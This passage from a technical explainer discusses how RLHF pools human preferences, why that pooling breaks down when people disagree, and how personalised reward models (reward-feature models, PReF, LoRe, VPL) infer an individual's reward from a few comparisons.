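Siththaranjan and colleagues found a condition under which the pooled reward ranks responses by average reward. Each person's reward for a response is the population average plus a personal deviation. If the deviations for all responses are independent and have the same distribution, and that distribution is not too unusual, the two rankings agree. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, because a tired rater is about as likely to overrate one response as another. The grant example violates it badly because people's rewards for the answer that mentions the grant are spread between −1 and 20, while the answer that leaves it out is worth the same to everyone.

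Outside such cases, no amount of anonymous comparison data is enough to rank responses by average reward. The proof uses two populations that both give response A a reward of 0. In one, half the people give B a reward of 3 and half give it −1, so B's average is 1. In the other, half give B a reward of 1 and half give it −3, so B's average is −1. If people always pick what they prefer, both populations split evenly between A and B. A learning method therefore receives the same data from each and must produce the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of them.

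A single person's wavering reveals how strong their preferences are, but this doesn't work for a population when the data don't show who wavered. In the noisy version of the grant example, 42% of comparisons favour the grant answer. The result would also be 42% if every student mildly preferred to leave the grant out, by a reward difference of 0.34. Yet the average reward of the grant answer is 3.2 higher than that of the alternative in the first population and 0.34 lower in the second. Shirali and colleagues proved that the problem remains for any rule in which the chance of choosing a response varies continuously with the difference in reward.

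### Is the average the right target?

These results are an argument against pooling only if a shared system should maximise average reward. In defence of the average, Shirali and colleagues argue that adding a constant to all of one person's rewards does not change that person's choices and should not change the group's ranking either. Only a weighted sum of people's rewards has this property, which rules out, for example, picking the response whose least satisfied user has the highest reward. Equal weights, which give the same ranking as the average, treat people equally.

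This argument deals with the arbitrary constant but not the unit of measurement, which depends on how much each person's choices waver. Someone who answers consistently therefore gets larger rewards than someone who cares just as much but answers carelessly, and so has more influence on an average. The claim that the grant is worth 20 units to one student and lowers another student's reward by 1 needs evidence beyond their choices, such as what each student stands to lose.

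The Borda count does not compare how strongly different people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to replacing each person's reward for a response with its percentile among that person's own rewards, then averaging the percentiles. Someone with extreme preferences therefore has no more influence than anyone else. This hurts the low-income students, but it also protects everyone from a small group with fanatical views. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

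Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. Critics usually complain that it also favours bland ones. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of reader. The first gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones, yet the pooled reward ranks medium summaries first. Medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons, however, so their fitted reward is only about 0.01 higher. Two of the three types prefer a medium summary to a short one, and two prefer it to a long one, so it is a defensible choice for a system that can write only one summary for everybody.

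There is also a strong statistical case for pooling. When people want the same thing and disagree only by mistake, pooling their choices removes most of the mistakes. If each rater picks the better response 73% of the time, a majority of nine independent raters picks it about 93% of the time. Training a separate model for each rater would lose this benefit. Shirali and colleagues add that a shared policy may be preferable where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and it is unavoidable when the system cannot tell what type of user it is serving. Halpern and colleagues note the concern that personalised systems could narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

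Pooling everyone's comparisons into one Bradley-Terry reward can lose more average reward than necessary. Halpern and colleagues report worst-case bounds for populations whose members choose fairly consistently between good and bad responses. No method that receives one anonymous comparison from each rater can guarantee the best average, but Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats, comes as close as any method can. The worst case for the Bradley-Terry reward is at least about twice as bad. These bounds are for the least favourable population, so typical losses could be much smaller.

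### A reason to lie

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive. Suppose 60 raters prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X, while all 100 think Z is the worst. X wins 60% of its comparisons with Y and all of its comparisons with Z, for an average of 80%. Y's average is 70%. The 40 raters already choose Y in every comparison, so they can't raise its average. But they can lower X's by falsely reporting that they prefer Z to X. X's win rate against Z then falls to 60%, its average also falls to 60%, and Y comes first.

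Swaying a reward model by misreporting preferences takes many raters who share an aim and have some idea of how the others will choose. Contractors who are paid to follow written instructions have little reason to try. Users whose everyday feedback trains a product have more reason to, particularly on political topics. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the incentive to misreport from theory and do not report any case of raters acting on it.

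### Why RLHF works despite these defects

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why a method with so many theoretical faults produces good chatbots. One fault is that it can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to every other response, such as A in the table above. They note that developers usually pay for only one rater per pair, so each pair's recorded win rate is either 0% or 100%. If every pair has one label and one response wins all its comparisons, its average win rate is 100%. Every other response has lost to it and so has a lower average, which means the reward model will rank it first.

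The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds because it concerns the recorded labels, and with one label per pair, a single rater's choice counts as the majority. In the grant example, that rater would be a low-income student one time in five. A reward model also has to generalise across thousands of similar prompts labelled by different people, so much of the averaging between raters returns in practice. Xiao and colleagues themselves call RLHF's good behaviour here a largely incidental result of limited budgets.

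If developers do collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote on each pair before training. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in majority votes. Response A would beat both other responses and come first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already combine labels this way. But a majority vote treats a split of 51 to 49 the same as a unanimous choice, and it would still leave out the grant.

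Xiao and colleagues also argue that a system that writes many answers need not choose one winner. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% another, the system could give the first response 60% of the time. They show that a reward model keeps these proportions when a single Bradley-Terry reward fits everyone's choices. They also show that RLHF fails a similar test of fairness between groups when no single reward can fit the groups' preferences.

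A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that people agree about much of what developers ask them, as InstructGPT's contractors did. Most people prefer a correct, readable answer to a confused one, so almost any voting rule would reach the same result. The choice of rule matters for questions where people disagree, but these have little effect on an overall satisfaction score.

### A spread of rewards for each response

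A developer might at least want to know where raters disagree. Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of possible rewards. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$ for each response, which describe a bell curve. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is the chance that a random draw from A's curve exceeds a random draw from B's:

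$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If A's mean is 1 higher and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters choose A. If A's spread is 2, it predicts 69%. A second version of the method assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced reward levels.

The method measures how much hidden context a dataset contains by calculating the explained variance, $r^2$. This is the share of variation in reward that comes from differences between the responses' means. The rest comes from the spread around each mean. A value of 1 would mean that hidden context has no effect.

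Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons published by Anthropic, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained on each set separately and on both together, without telling the combined model which aim applied to which comparison. With the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the combined data. With the ten-level version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict, since $r^2$ was lowest for the combined data in each. But the same value, 0.53, came from mixed aims in the bell-curve version and from harmlessness alone in the ten-level version. An $r^2$ is therefore useful for comparing datasets with the same version of the method, but means little alone.

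In the original data, most harmlessness comparisons involved prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, so a model could guess the raters' aim from the prompt. To make this harder, the researchers also had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite aim. The test shows that the method can find a strong conflict built into the data, but differences between people's tastes may be subtler.

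Knowing the spread can improve safety. The researchers tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25% of pairs. When they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range in the ten-level version, this fell to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Scoring by the low end suits responses that some raters consider dangerous, but it would not help the low-income students, because the worst case for the grant answer is a loss of 1.

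The spread also shows only that people differ over a response, not what any particular person wants, so a response to a student's question about paying for college gets the same range of rewards whatever the student's family earns. The estimated spread also depends on the form assumed for the ranges. Shirali and colleagues proved that standard methods cannot use anonymous comparisons alone, even an unlimited number of them, to reliably estimate how much reward gaps vary from person to person. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when their method's estimates are accurate.

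### Noise or real disagreement?

A wide spread could also mean that raters are careless. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference, so a developer cannot tell from them why raters split evenly between two responses. If everyone is choosing at random, the developer should average out the noise. If half the raters firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other, the developer should personalise. If nobody has a preference and the form did not let them say so, the developer should ask a better question.

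Asking some raters the same question twice separates noise from lasting disagreement. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the chance that two different people make opposite choices, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one person makes opposite choices on two occasions. Then

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendencies and 1 if people are evenly split and never change their answers. Suppose different people disagree 27% of the time, roughly as InstructGPT's contractors did, and the same person disagrees with themselves 10% of the time. The difference is 17 points, so $\tau$ is 0.34, and most of the disagreement would be real. If people reversed their own choices 25% of the time, nearly all of it would be noise. To find hidden ties, developers can let raters decline to choose.

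Saravanan and colleagues tested these ideas only on simulated raters who behaved as the theory assumes. The formula requires a person's two answers to be independent apart from their lasting tendencies. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make noise look like a lasting tendency. The researchers acknowledge that a lasting difference can also come from how someone reads the instructions. A developer might want to correct that kind of difference rather than cater to it.

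*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that uses raters' group membership to remove errors while keeping systematic disagreements. This model can use existing datasets, but only if they record the groups that matter. In the grant example, someone would have had to ask raters about their income.

### What a second answer makes possible

Knowing that the same person made two comparisons also helps with training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Chidambaram and colleagues showing that binary choices can mix different groups' preferences in a way that only richer feedback can separate. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is. A developer could then choose, for example, between maximising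 the average and protecting the worst-off group.

Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs of comparisons to correct DPO. Ordinary DPO assumes that the share of people who prefer a response depends only on the average reward gap. In the grant example, an average gap of 3.2 would imply that 96% prefer the grant answer, but the real share is 42%. The correction estimates how much the gap varies between people and uses that to adjust the predicted share. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average reward. However, the correction is an approximation that suits moderate disagreement, and in the grant example it gives a predicted share below zero.

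An exact method exists if every type of user labels every pair, and it uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing B are $e$ raised to the sum of all their reward gaps, so the log of those odds divided by the number of types is the average gap. This can waste most of the data. If four types each lose 1 unit from the grant information and a fifth gains 20, all five would agree on only about one comparison in 200. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any exact method that trains the policy directly from these labels must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

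A practical alternative is to fit a separate reward for each type of user, average those rewards and use the result to relabel the training data. This keeps the information in the disagreements, but it requires more training and storage, and users of each type must supply enough comparisons to fit their reward.

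## How can shared features turn a few comparisons into a personal reward?

One person gives too few comparisons to fit a reward from scratch. A personal reward model, which can score the same response differently for different people, therefore has to learn mostly from other people's comparisons. The simplest design assumes that everyone judges responses by the same qualities and that people differ only in how much each quality matters to them.

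*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reward-feature model. Two other groups published nearly the same design that year.

### Shared features and personal weights

The reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ for person $h$ is

$$r_h(x,y) = \phi(x,y)\cdot \mathbf{w}_h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(x,y)\, w_{h,i}$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers, called reward features, which one neural network computes for everybody. The user vector $\mathbf{w}_h$ lists the weight that person $h$ gives to each feature. The formula multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, an operation called the inner product.

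Suppose the network scores each response on two features, detail and warmth, and these scores are the same for every user. Response A scores 2 for detail and 1 for warmth, while response B scores 0.5 and 0. A user who dislikes detail and mildly likes warmth has the vector (−1, 0.5). For this user, A's reward is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 and B's is −0.5. B's reward is higher by 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model the user picks B about 73% of the time. Another user, who likes detail, has the vector (1, 0.5). The rewards are then 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B, and this user picks A about 88% of the time.

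The idea is older than language models. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces it to collaborative ranking, a method from recommender systems. A table of rewards with a row for each of 1,000 users and a column for each of 10,000 items has 10 million entries. If ten features explain everyone's tastes, ten numbers for each user and ten for each item are enough to fill it in, or 110,000 numbers in total. A film service can learn the ten numbers for each film because many people rate the same films, but a chatbot's responses are nearly always new, so a network has to compute their features from the text.

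### Learning the features from many raters

Training requires one thing that pooled training discards, a label showing which comparisons came from the same rater. The label can be an anonymous number. Barreto and colleagues start with an ordinary language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs $d$ numbers. They then fit the network and all the raters' vectors together, by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss with the personal reward in it:

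$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}_h\cdot[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Two raters who make opposite choices no longer cancel each other out. The loss can fall for both if the two responses differ on some feature and the raters give it weights of opposite sign. Disagreement therefore helps the network find features, and the raters never have to explain their choices or name the qualities they care about.

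But the raters must have different tastes. If one has the vector (−1, 0.5) and another (−2, 1), they have the same tastes and the second just chooses more consistently. A network trained on such raters could learn a single mixture of detail and warmth, which would be of little use for a newcomer who likes both. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that diversity among users is both necessary and sufficient for personalisation in this kind of model. The model also needs enough features to represent everyone's tastes, but Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many it can turn into a separate reward model for each rater and learn nothing that carries over to other people.

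The learned features don't have to match named qualities. In the example, the network could just as well learn "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth". The first user's vector would then be (−0.25, −0.75), and every reward would stay the same. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) points out that with unrestricted weights, comparisons can identify a user's overall reward but not the individual features. A large weight on a feature therefore means little until someone works out what that feature measures, and retraining may produce a different set of features.

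This freedom also makes training unstable. The loss depends on the product of two unknowns, the features and the weights, so training from different random starting points can end in different places. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the design called PReF, which reduces the problem in two ways. Before training, PReF arranges the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table, and these give the starting values for the features and weights. During training, PReF also penalises large user vectors, which stops the weights from growing while the features shrink to compensate. Without either step, results varied more between training runs.

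The table is useful only if many people judge the same pairs, and few datasets are like this. In PRISM, each participant held their own conversations with chatbots, so participants judged almost none of the same pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models simulate PRISM's participants and supply about 50 judgments per prompt.

### Fitting a new person's weights

When a new person arrives, we keep the network fixed and estimate only their user vector, a step called adaptation. Because the features of each response are already known, this is ordinary logistic regression with $d$ unknowns. Unlike joint training, it has no suboptimal local minima where the fit can get stuck.

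In the two-feature example, we can picture the user vector as an arrow on a flat surface. Its direction gives the person's relative tastes and its length gives how consistently they choose. Before any answers, the arrow could point anywhere in a full circle of 360 degrees. If the person always picked the response with the higher reward, each answer would rule out all the directions on one side of a line:

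| Choice | Extra detail and warmth in the chosen response | What must be true of the weights | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −1.5 and −1 | 1.5 × detail weight + warmth weight is below 0 | 180° |
| C over D | 0 and 1 | warmth weight is above 0 | 56° |
| E over F | 1 and 3 | detail weight + 3 × warmth weight is above 0 | 38° |

The first two answers are consistent only with a person who likes warmth and dislikes detail. The third shows that this person will accept one more unit of detail to get three more of warmth. We can also use these three answers to predict the person's choices between responses they have never seen.

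People's choices are noisy, so an answer makes some weights less plausible without ruling them out. A person with the vector (−1, 0.5) picks B over A 73% of the time, while a person with (1, 0.5) does so 12% of the time. Seeing that choice therefore raises the odds of the first vector over the second about sixfold. Someone whose true vector is (−1, 0.5) would give all three answers in the table only about 28% of the time. With more features, more weight vectors can explain the same few answers.

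If a person's answers don't contradict one another, logistic regression keeps lengthening their user vector without limit, just as a pooled reward model can become too confident about a single choice. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore penalise long user vectors during adaptation as well. The penalty pulls a new person's weights towards zero, which represents someone with no preferences.

It may be better to start from the average person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a study of image generation, writes each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation and penalises only the deviation. It reports that this helps most when each user gives only a few comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues split the weights in the same way. Before a new person makes any comparisons, the model's predictions for them are the same as for the population. Their comparisons then move the predictions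 away from that starting point.

### Testing the idea on simulated people

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated users whose tastes they knew exactly. They wrote formulas for 13 qualities of a response. Some were superficial, such as length and the proportions of vowels and punctuation marks. Others depended on grammar or meaning, such as the proportions of adverbs and of synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user either liked or disliked each quality, which allows 8,192 possible users, and always chose the response with the higher total. The researchers usually gave each quality a 70% chance of being liked, so that users agreed on some things.

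The model was a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters. It trained on the choices of 60 simulated raters among about 61,000 pairs of chatbot responses. The researchers did not give it the 13 formulas, so it had to learn its own features, usually 32 of them. They then tested it on 500 unseen users. A pooled reward model predicted 62.6% of these users' choices. The reward-feature model did better with enough comparisons from each user:

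| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Most of the gain came within the first 30 comparisons, though the estimate for 30 is uncertain by about ±8 points. With 5 comparisons or fewer, the personal reward was less accurate than the pooled one.

Training on more raters improved the results, in line with an error bound that the researchers derived. Disagreement among users lowered the pooled model's accuracy but had little effect on the reward-feature model when it had at least 32 features. The researchers also used both models to choose from up to 40 new responses to each prompt. The simulated users preferred the reward-feature model's choices more often, and its advantage grew with the number of responses to choose from.

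To test whether the rater labels mattered, Barreto and colleagues took the pooled model, which was trained without those labels, and replaced its last layer with a separate one for each of the 500 users, fitted to that user's 10 comparisons. Accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as without adaptation. They conclude that features learned without data on who chose what do not capture how people differ. Pooled training does tend to drop a quality that half the raters like and half dislike, because it does little to improve the model's predictions. But the comparison was somewhat uneven, because the pooled model's features required 1,024 weights per user and the reward-feature model's only 32. Ten comparisons are very little data for fitting 1,024 weights, so some of the gap in accuracy may come from the number of weights and not from the missing labels.

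More flexible ways of combining the features did worse. When the researchers kept the language model fixed and trained a small network of three or five layers along with the users' vectors, accuracy was 55% and 52% with 10 comparisons, and at most 57% with 100.

Barreto and colleagues also tested two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on the same task. Given 10 of a user's choices in the prompt, both predicted another choice no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the models ignored the examples and used their built-in standard for a good answer, which is unrelated to the number of vowels. To check this, they simulated a user who cared only about helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4. Gemini correctly predicted 63.4% of this user's choices without examples and 62.0% with 10, while GPT-4o correctly predicted 63.9% with 10.

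This is weak evidence about what language models can do. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. The researchers also told them to act as impartial judges and be as objective as possible, and presented the earlier choices as help with understanding the task. They did not tell the models that the choices came from one person whose tastes they should predict.

The simulated users suited the reward-feature model very well because their preferences were weighted sums of shared qualities and they never made mistakes. A further experiment relaxed these conditions by using existing reward models as the users, eight on one dataset and ten on another. The researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three of these users disagreed with the majority, trained on all but one of the users, and adapted to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or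 beat the alternatives in most cases. The reward models used as users had learned from human comparisons, but each reflects the average of a group, so the experiment still did not test adaptation to individual people.

### Choosing which questions to ask

If a person will answer only ten questions, it helps to choose them well. A second question about warmth teaches little if the first already settled it. PReF therefore looks for the pair of responses whose reward gap it is least sure of for this person. Write $\mathbf{d}$ for the difference between the features of two responses. Up to a constant, the uncertainty about a pair is

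$$U(\mathbf{d}) = \sqrt{\mathbf{d}^\top H^{-1}\mathbf{d}}, \qquad H = \beta I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\mathbf{d}_s\mathbf{d}_s^\top$$

The sum runs over the questions the person has answered, and $p_s$ is the probability the fitted model gives to the answer to question $s$. The matrix $H$ measures how much the answers tell us about each direction in the space of features. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty on long user vectors. The factor $p_s(1-p_s)$ is 0.25 when both answers were equally likely and about 0.05 when the answer given was 95% likely, so a predictable answer counts for about a fifth as much.

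Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the person has answered one question, choosing the warmer of two responses that differed by one unit of warmth and nothing else. The fitted weight on warmth is then about 1.6. The uncertainty is 2.1 for another pair like that one and 3.2 for a pair that differs by one unit of detail, so the next question should be about detail. PReF steers a language model to write two responses that differ as much as possible in the most uncertain direction, so it doesn't have to find such a pair in a dataset.

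In a test on simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random. The method relies on people answering these questions by the same rule as any others. The simulated users presumably did, but real people might answer less consistently when the two responses are written to be extreme.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran most of their experiments on two groups of simulated users. For the first, a language model judged responses as 84 invented people, each with two traits, such as a preference for short or informal answers. The second group was the PRISM participants, with their judgments simulated. The researchers measured how well a model predicted users' choices by the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect prediction. With fewer than 10 answers from a new user, PReF scored 10% to 15% higher than a pooled reward model.

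A separate reward model for each user did poorly in the same tests, because it had to learn from one person's answers what every other method had learned from the whole group. It needed about 25 times as many answers to match PReF. When each user gave 40 answers, using more than about six features in PReF brought little benefit.

PReF also includes a trial with 28 real volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 choices determined the volunteer's weights on the features learned from the 84 invented users. The other 15 pairs each contained GPT-4o's usual answer and a version of it adapted to those weights. Volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

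Features learned from invented people worked at all on real ones, which is encouraging. But the result doesn't establish that each volunteer needed their own version. If most of them liked shorter answers, for example, a single version with shorter answers for everyone could have won about as often. Giving some volunteers a version adapted to somebody else's weights would have distinguished between these explanations.

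### Weights that cannot be negative

LoRe (low-rank reward modelling), the version by Bose and colleagues, starts from an existing pooled reward model and leaves that model's internal summary of each response unchanged. It then uses raters' labelled comparisons to learn a few weighted sums of the numbers in the summary. These sums are the features.

In LoRe, a user's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so each person's reward is a blend of the shared ones. This leaves fewer possibilities to search when data are scarce, but it also rules out weights that some people would need, such as (−1, 0.5). To represent a dislike of detail, the model needs a separate feature for brevity. Because the total is fixed, the model also cannot represent two people who have the same tastes but differ in how consistently they choose, unless further features make up for it.

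Eldagla and colleagues showed the effect of the first restriction on 60 simulated people with conflicting tastes. With one feature, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. With two features, LoRe also reached 89%, because the second feature could be the reverse of the first.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated and real users. Each simulated user was a blend of ten existing reward models. LoRe trained on 1,000 of these users and was tested on 1,000 others. After 9 comparisons from each unseen user, it predicted 93% of choices in the most varied population, compared with 86% for a pooled model. The task was easier than it sounds because nearly every user in that population closely matched one of the ten reward models, so the 9 comparisons were mainly needed to identify which one. Using only the best and worst of eight responses in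 each comparison also made the choices easier to predict.

The real users were 40 paid workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and 1,286 PRISM participants. Half of each group served as unseen users. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe beat the pooled model in both groups, even though the PRISM participants gave fewer than four comparisons each on average. Eldagla and colleagues tried to reproduce the results but got lower accuracies. They write that, according to correspondence with LoRe's developers, an error in the released data-preparation code had affected the published figures. When they corrected the error, allowed negative weights and tested on real users, the personal part of the weights did not reliably improve accuracy.

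### Components that people can read

A person might want to see what a system has inferred about them, and a developer might want to check it. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name each of PReF's features based on the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. Some names, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled the traits the researchers had given their invented users.

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the components easier to interpret by changing how they are trained. They used a mixture-of-experts reward model, which combines several small reward models called experts. A router sets the weight of each expert based on the prompt, so the weights depend on the request as well as on the person. To adapt the model to a new set of preferences, they retrain the router and leave the experts unchanged.

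With ordinary training, the router gave all the experts nearly equal weight and the experts behaved much alike. Wang and colleagues added three penalties to the loss. The first pushes the router to rely on few experts for each prompt, the second keeps all the experts in use across prompts, and the third penalizes similarity in how different experts score pairs of responses.

They tested the result on Reddit questions about academic subjects, professional problems, cooking and fiction, without giving the model those categories. For each expert, they took the 50 test questions on which the router relied on it most. On average, 84.8% of these came from the expert's main category, compared with 60.8% under ordinary training. On a broader dataset, a language model could describe in plain words what the experts handled, such as competitive mathematics problems for one and requests for advice or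 feedback for another.

The penalties lowered accuracy on general preferences by 1 to 3 points but made adaptation much more effective. Wang and colleagues adapted the model to seven criteria, such as humour and scientific rigour, using 50 comparisons for each. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the same model with ordinary training rose by 9.6 points to 53.5%. Five comparisons were enough for about 14 points of the gain. The model had a lot of room to improve because several of the criteria favour responses that people generally like less, so it was right less than half the time before adaptation.

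The advantage depended on the training data. With experts trained on comparisons from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, the penalised model reached 79.2% after adaptation and the ordinary one 78.7%. A simple weighted combination of 20 reward models did slightly better, at 80.0%.

None of these adaptation tests involved real individuals. The seven criteria are labels in a dataset, and each is simpler than a person's tastes. Adapting the model to five simulated users, again blends of ten reward models, gained 2.5 points. An ordinary reward model already predicted 92% of those users' choices, so there was little room for personalisation to help.

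The descriptions are also a limited guide to a person's tastes. The router receives only the prompt, so an expert's description covers the kind of request it handles, not what it rewards in a response. After adaptation to "innovativeness", the expert that gained the most weight handled questions containing a factual error, a logical fallacy or an absurd premise. A user who saw this description in a profile of their tastes would have trouble recognising themselves or knowing what to correct.

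## What other ways are there to infer a new person's reward from a short history?

A reward-feature model fits a new person's weights to that person's answers and assumes that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same features. Other methods change one or both of these parts. Some learn from earlier raters how to turn answers into a user vector, or where to start the fitting. Others represent tastes in a different form, or use data that don't identify the rater. The methods also differ in how they assume people resemble one another, and that assumption largely determines the inferred reward when a person has given only a few answers.

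### An encoder for a person's choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. The first, called the encoder, takes a person's comparisons and returns a probability distribution over user vectors, with a mean and a spread for each number in the vector. The second is a reward model that takes a prompt, a response and a user vector $z$ drawn from that distribution. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

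$$P(A \succ B \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,A,z) - r_\theta(x,B,z)\big)$$

The encoder infers a new person's vector from their comparisons in a single pass, without fitting. It also returns a spread, which shows how uncertain the vector remains given those comparisons.

The natural way to train the networks would be to average the probability of each person's choices over every possible user vector, but this takes too much computation. Variational preference learning (VPL) instead maximises a quantity that is easier to calculate, called the evidence lower bound:

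$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\psi(z\mid D_h)}\big[\log P(\text{choices of } h \mid z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

$D_h$ is the set of comparisons from person $h$, and $q_\psi$ is the distribution that the encoder, with parameters $\psi$, returns for them. The first term rewards the networks for making the person's choices probable. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the encoder when $q_\psi$ differs from $p(z)$, a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 that describes a person who has not answered anything yet. If the encoder returns a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 for one number in the vector, the penalty for that number is 0.82, multiplied by $\beta$. If it returns 0 and 1, the penalty is zero. Any information the encoder passes on about a person therefore adds to the penalty, which discourages it from inferring too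 much from a few answers.

For language models, Poddar and colleagues use a pretrained model to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then combines the lists for the two responses in each comparison, and an attention layer combines the results into one summary of the person's choices. They found it essential to repeat each training comparison 4 or 8 times, each time with a different sample of the same person's other choices.

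Like a reward-feature model, VPL needs only anonymous rater labels for training. It assumes that people who choose alike on a few pairs will choose alike on others. VPL is more flexible than a reward-feature model because its reward network can represent tastes that are not weighted sums of features. But its encoder learned to interpret choices only from the raters in the training data, so it may give someone with an unusual combination of tastes the vector of a more ordinary person who gave the same answers.

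### Rewards on different scales

We can infer little about the size of a consistent person's rewards from comparisons. If two responses' rewards differ by 5, the model predicts that the person will pick the better one 99.3% of the time, so a difference of 50 fits their choices about equally well. Poddar and colleagues found that different user vectors produced rewards on vastly different scales. This is harmless when predicting choices, but they also wanted to train a single policy for everyone that takes the user vector as an input. In that training, people with larger rewards have more influence on the policy.

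To fix this, they replace each reward with the average chance that the person would prefer that outcome to the others in the data. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2 to one person and 0, 10 and 20 to another. Comparing each outcome with the other two gives rescaled rewards of 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81 for the first person and 0.00, 0.50 and 1.00 for the second. The range of the second person's rewards was ten times the first person's, and is now about 1.6 times. This is the Borda count again, applied to one person instead of a population, so the rescaled rewards also depend on which other outcomes are in the data.

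Poddar and colleagues tested the policies on simulated robots whose users wanted different things, such as reaching a goal of a particular colour in a maze or putting a bowl in a particular place in a home. A policy trained on a pooled reward went to a wrong goal in the maze. A policy trained with VPL and rescaled rewards did about as well as one told each user's goal. Choosing the most informative questions halved the number a new user had to answer.

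The language experiments also used simulated people. In the Pets dataset, two kinds of user agreed on the best and worst of four animals but disagreed about the two in between. In UF-P-2, each user chose according to GPT-4's scores for either helpfulness or honesty, and the researchers removed pairs on which all users agreed. After seeing a handful of a user's choices, VPL correctly predicted 75% of the user's other choices on UF-P-2, while a pooled reward model predicted 50%. On UF-P-4, which had four kinds of user, the figures were 61% and 53%. VPL still beat the pooled model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices given to its encoder. However, it only had to distinguish two or four types of simulated user, all of which had appeared many times in its training data.

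### When the model ignores the user

VPL can fail in a way that overall accuracy does not reveal. The reward network receives the full prompt and response, so it can predict many choices without the user vector. If the vector is noisy early in training, the network may learn to ignore it. Information from the encoder then no longer improves predictions, and training can bring the encoder's penalty to zero by making it return the same bell curve for everybody. This failure, which statisticians call posterior collapse, leaves a pooled reward model with an unused input.

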